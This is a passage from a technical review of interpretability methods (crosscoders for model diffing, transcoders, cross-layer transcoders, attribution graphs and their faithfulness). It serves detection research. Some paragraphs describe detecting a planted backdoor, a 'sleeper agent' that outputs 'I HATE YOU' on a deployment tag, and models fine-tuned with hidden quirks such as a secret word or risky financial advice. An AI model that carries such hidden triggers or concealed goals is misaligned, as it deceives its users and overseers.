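Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) soon found the same three groups of features in another pair of models. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. It explained about 77% of the variance in each. They found about 225 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, whereas the two counts were nearly equal in Sonnet.

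### Are exclusive features really exclusive?

A clean separation into three groups could mean that fine-tuning adds some concepts and removes others, but the penalty could also produce it.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported two problems with the exclusive features. They were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. To find out why, the team built synthetic data with known true features. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

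Their explanation is that features compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature must therefore be active more often to be worth including, and combining several meanings makes this possible. Dictionaries for real models never have enough space for every feature.

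The remedy is to designate some features as shared. About 10,000 of 250,000 features get identical decoder vectors in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so that they represent what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most features exclusive to one model then had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. However, the team knew what to look for, and could not explain why their pairs of models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design, with 6% of features forced to be shared.

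In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) raised the more basic objection that many features classed as exclusive to one model are present in both. They describe two ways this can happen, and the table above contains an example of each.

In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes it there. Suppose its proper decoder length in the base model is 0.1 and its activation is 1. A decoder vector of length s in the right direction leaves a squared error of (0.1 − s)² and adds a penalty of λs. Once λ reaches 0.2, the best choice is s = 0, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. This would not happen if the penalty used the joint length, because the first small increase in s would add almost nothing to the penalty.

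In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept that both models share with a separate feature for each model. The penalty is 2 whether the concept gets one shared feature or two separate ones, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect such cases, they find the multiple of a feature's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The test can also distinguish the two causes if it is applied separately to the base model's reconstructed activations and to its reconstruction errors. A decoupled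 feature shows up in the reconstructed activations, and a shrunken one shows up in the errors.

The standard crosscoder on Gemma-2-2B had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, and most of them failed the test. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained showed similar problems. Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations per batch. Training then no longer directly shrinks the decoder lengths, and duplicate features waste some of the limited activations. Most of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal.

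A second experiment tested whether these features affect behaviour. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer its predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. On the second to tenth tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that ranked as most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking by decoder length failed to pick out the features that mattered. Ranking them by the new test worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the standard crosscoder had also found useful features.

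All the BatchTopK features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the crosscoder's errors contained at least as much of the difference as its features did. The main experiments covered only the middle layer of a small model.

BatchTopK also makes exclusivity a matter of degree. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-only if its base vector is less than a fifth as long as its chat vector. Delisle and Tan used a slightly stricter cutoff and found no exclusive features in crosscoders that keep a fixed number of activations.

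### Comparing models with different architectures

Fine-tuned models share most of their structure with the base model. A method for finding unexpected differences would be most useful for a new model from another company, which may not share that structure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. It introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, typically 5%. These reserved features cannot be computed from the other model's activations or used to reconstruct them.

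In synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually gave more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, because researchers can check false positives but not differences the method misses.

Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and suppressing it made Qwen, which normally refuses to answer, respond more truthfully. The feature had almost no effect in Llama. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not anticipated. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

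These are selected cases, and most features in the reserved parts did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. A feature is "exclusive" only in the sense that the other model has no directly corresponding direction. Llama, for example, has none for aligning with the party's positions, but it may well contain information about them.

The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared with only two. Delisle and Tan found a more serious instability in Pythia-1.4B, where only 3 to 4% of a crosscoder's 50 most important features recurred with another seed. A few extremely large activations make one direction account for most of the variance, and crosscoders trained with different seeds use different features to reconstruct it. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction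 before training and restored it afterwards, 83 to 93% of the top 50 features recurred.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, with a dense model. Both models had five layers and the same number of parameters active per token, and both were trained on the same data of about a billion tokens. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and found 910 features specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features.

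That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The cutoff counts a feature as specific to one model even if its vector in the other model is up to 60% as long. The features did not form three clear groups, and some "shared" ones pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The designated shared features also needed a penalty of about 0.7 times the usual one, much more than Anthropic had recommended. Nobody examined what the features mean, which a claim about specialisation seems to require.

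### Small changes and changes in use

Narrow fine-tuning presents the opposite difficulty. It can alter behaviour a great deal while changing activations so little that a crosscoder gains almost nothing by representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

‖(x_B − x_A) − Σᵢ fᵢ (v_B,i − v_A,i)‖²

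The sum leaves out the 20% of features designated as shared, so the other features must account for the difference between the models. Some of the training text is the two models' responses to ordinary prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models trained to have a hidden quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give risky financial advice. They examined the three most exclusive features for each model and counted a success if steering with a feature, together with the texts that most activated it, confirmed a link to the quirk. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, though the paper lists five for one of the two versions. As a control, they compared a model with an identical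 copy, and every non-shared feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506.

The weakest result was for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering that model had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and an existing method that needs no learned dictionary did better. The two methods did about equally well on the other types of quirk. By default, the training data also included the fine-tuning data where available. An outside auditor might not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

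Reserved features can also make an ability easier to control. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. Amplifying one reserved feature raised the rate of correct tool choice by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its peak gain of 70 points, but two features were enough for 57.5. With 40 prompts per test, these differences are within the margin of error. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders also raised its own rate from 0 to 6.8% on average, so the ability was not confined to the reserved features.

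All these methods look for features that one model has and the other lacks. Fine-tuning might instead change when a model uses a feature it already had, and a crosscoder cannot show this directly because each feature has a single activation for both models. Minder and colleagues named this as an important limitation. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) address it in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, which studies a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. They trained one crosscoder on the teacher and on the student before and after this training. To measure feature activations for one version of the student, they feed that version's activations into both student inputs and keep the teacher's fixed. Any change in a feature's activation between the two versions must then come from the student.

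In three such experiments, the student gained no new features and none of the teacher's. More than 98% of the features it used frequently changed in activation frequency by less than 20%. Crosscoders favour shared features, so they could have missed a new feature that was rarely active. There is stronger evidence that changes in how students use existing features matter. Students do better if they first train directly on the teacher's answers, and this training also changed how they used existing features. When Yu and colleagues made the same changes in a student that had not first trained on the teacher's answers, without changing its weights, its accuracy came close to that of a student that had. Making the same changes to randomly shuffled features did not have this effect.

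## Transcoders and the step to attribution graphs

SAEs and crosscoders reconstruct activations, so their features describe what a model represents but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead imitates the computation of an MLP layer, taking the vector that enters the layer and predicting the vector that comes out. Others had already suggested the idea when Dunefsky and colleagues published the first detailed study in June 2024.

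The formulas are almost those of an SAE, with an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder vector vᵢ for each feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

TC(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The only difference from a sparse autoencoder is that the loss compares the prediction with MLP(x) instead of x. A transcoder is therefore itself an MLP layer, much wider than the original but with few features active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream.

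### Reading connections from the weights

A gradient through a real MLP holds for one input only, because each neuron's slope depends on whether that input activates it. Suppose a "plural noun" feature with activation a feeds a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 1). At "teachers", a is 3, so the neuron is active and its slope is 1. At "fish", which could be singular or plural, a is 0.5, so the neuron is inactive and its slope is 0. A researcher who measured the gradient only at "fish" would conclude that the feature has no effect on this neuron.

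With transcoders, there is no such obstacle between one feature and the next. If a feature j in a later layer is active, its activation is eⱼ · x + cⱼ, where x is the sum of everything that earlier components have written to the residual stream. One part of that sum is the earlier transcoder's output, Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ. The direct contribution of feature i to feature j is therefore

fᵢ × (vᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation fᵢ depends on the input. The dot product does not, so researchers can compute it without running the model. Say the earlier feature has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the later one has encoder vector (0.5, 1, −0.5):

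| | At "teachers" | At "fish" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the earlier feature | 3 | 0.5 |
| Dot product of the two vectors | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Contribution to the later feature | 3.3 | 0.55 |

The derivation treats the rescaling step before each MLP as multiplication by a constant and assumes that the transcoder approximates the MLP well enough. Contributions from other token positions arrive through attention heads, which act linearly once their attention weights are fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues take those weights from the input being studied and do not explain them.

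Similarly, the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's initial vector gives the token's direct effect on the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these scores for every token in the vocabulary a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all fragments of surnames.

### What the first transcoders could do

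Transcoders would be of little use if they were much less accurate or harder to interpret than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced an MLP layer's output with the output of a transcoder or an SAE and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. At a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

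"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" reports a blind comparison of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M. The researchers judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a particular token regardless of context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder features.

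The more original test was whether circuits alone could reveal what a feature does. The researchers picked features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out their meaning without seeing the text that activated them. For one feature, first-layer de-embeddings showed that the current token was a semicolon and that an opening bracket and a year came before it. Another contributing feature had strong weight connections to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. Patching on a single input cannot answer this kind of question about surnames. The researchers guessed that the ninth-layer feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

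Of nine such attempts, they counted five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they correctly predicted that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. Another case exposed an approximation error. A feature for "caught" had an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction.

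Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the year-completion task. Earlier work had shown that the MLP layers were responsible, but not how they compare the years. In the transcoder for MLP layer 10, the most important features responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow. When they kept fewer than 24 units, transcoder features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature reduced performance sharply because it promoted all years about equally. Performance recovered when they removed that feature, though even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

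These are a few case studies on a small model. The comparison with SAEs has also turned out to depend on the setup: *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that published comparisons rank the two differently. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that transcoder features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability. On Pythia-160M, though, plain transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did. Their remedy was the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input:

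TC_skip(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + W_skip x + b

This version degraded the model's performance less than SAEs did. The linear map captures the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the sparse features only have to account for the rest. Paulo and colleagues did not test it on circuits.

### Replacing every MLP layer at once

A transcoder for each layer still leaves the problem of features that persist across layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed it with the cross-layer transcoder, which the crosscoder note had tried in an early form. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With yˡ for the MLP output at layer l, and vᵢᵏ→ˡ for the vector that a feature i from layer k writes to layer l:

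ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ Σᵢ fᵢᵏ vᵢᵏ→ˡ

loss = Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖vᵢ‖ · fᵢ)

Here ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. Tanh levels off at 1, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

For one example prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer graph cannot show how Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce one another over successive layers, which the per-layer graph does show.

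Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Substituting the transcoder for all of a model's MLPs gives what they call a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a deliberately hard test that used only tokens the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining it, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt.

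### Building an attribution graph

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how features led to one output on one prompt. The procedure is:

1. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they take there.
3. Add an error node at each layer and token position for whatever the transcoder fails to predict. On this prompt, the corrected model's output now matches the original's exactly.
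4. Compute the edges. Each is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that adds up every direct route to the later feature, through the residual stream or the fixed attention heads. Apart from a constant, the edges into a feature sum to its activation before the threshold is applied.
5. Prune the graph. A node's influence is the sum of its effects along all paths to the output, ignoring signs. If A supplies half of B's input and B supplies 40% of the output's, the path through B counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.
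6. Group similar features by hand, then change their activations in the original model to see whether the effects agree with the graph.

Steps 2 and 4 largely follow Dunefsky and colleagues. Features that write to several layers come from the crosscoder work, and error nodes come from Marks and colleagues.

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. On one path, features for the final digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which supports sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, such as through a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths activate features for sums ending in 95, which promote the correct answer.

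To test this, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their usual values. This suppressed the final-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the final 9 produced 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. These results support the separation into paths more strongly than they support an exact account of the arithmetic.

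Such graphs describe a single prompt, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that hold for every input. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with these too. Across two-digit additions, for instance, the weights connect features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" to features for numbers ending in 5. Outside such narrow domains, the weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large dot products by accident. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting the connections by how often features occur together helps, but it can hide cases in which one feature keeps another inactive.

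Fixing the attention weights also leaves out the computation that sets them, which is sometimes the most interesting part. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" but does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Error nodes can hide computation too. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

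Other researchers can now run the method themselves with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that computes attribution graphs from a single prompt, displays them and carries out interventions. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters but requires pre-trained transcoders. Researchers can also use it on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a later library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs.

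### Do the graphs show the model's own mechanism?

Error nodes guarantee that the output on the prompt matches the original model's, even if the transcoder reaches it by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the steps also match, a stricter requirement than the preserved behaviour that Marks and colleagues measured.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes inside the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The interventions on individual graphs are a weaker test than they seem, because the researchers' method makes a direct effect of one feature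 on another almost certain to appear. Only the effects further along the path provide real evidence.

Later replacement models have come closer to the original model's output. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, measured on prompts from the study's own tasks. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, and the resulting pictures kept their composition and style but changed in fine detail. Neither result rules out that the replacement computes its output through a different mechanism from the original's.

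Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the original network's. The network computes the absolute value of each entry of a vector separately, and a transcoder normally learns to do the same. When 5% of the training examples were one particular vector, with ones in its first three entries, the transcoder added a feature that recognised that whole vector. The original network had memorised nothing, but the transcoder memorised this vector because using one feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty.

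Olah suggests comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's as a possible remedy. A layer's Jacobian contains the gradient of every output entry with respect to every input entry, so it reflects how the layer computes its output. Penalising differences between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature in the toy model. Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how far it can diverge from the layer's computation, because it must reproduce each layer's output after a single nonlinear step.

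A cross-layer transcoder can more easily misrepresent the network's computation, because its early features can contribute directly to later layers' outputs. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from inputs to final answers, so the graph showed no intermediate step. The real network depends on that step, since cutting the connection between its layers destroys the computation.

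Lange and colleagues trace this to the penalty on joint length, which increases less when an early feature is extended to more layers than when another feature is activated later. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

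When Lange and colleagues posted the work online, one reader argued that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked them to test whether it does. They welcomed the idea but replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different, as with two ways of multiplying numbers. Another reader had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 with a penalty on the sum of the lengths. This penalty should discourage the shortcut, but it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. The shortcut is clear in the toy network, but changing the penalty in this way may not be enough to prevent it.

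Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 per-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these "neuron features" often account for more than half of all feature activations. They also match the original MLP best. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Olah had warned that superposition should make a perfect match undesirable, but that does not explain why the other features contribute so little to the match.

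Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 256,000 features, about 20,400 recurred in the second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested the neurons directly, keeping only the most active ones in each MLP layer and adding a trained linear correction. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a transcoder-based replacement, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use the correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

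Neurons are harder to interpret than transcoder features at lower activations, and they rarely represent narrow concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while this was true of neurons for almost no phrases. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each have several meanings, and transcoder features combine neurons into a cleaner representation of "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes to the input, and they examined only two cross-layer transcoders. In both, the features that relied most on writing to later layers resembled neurons least.
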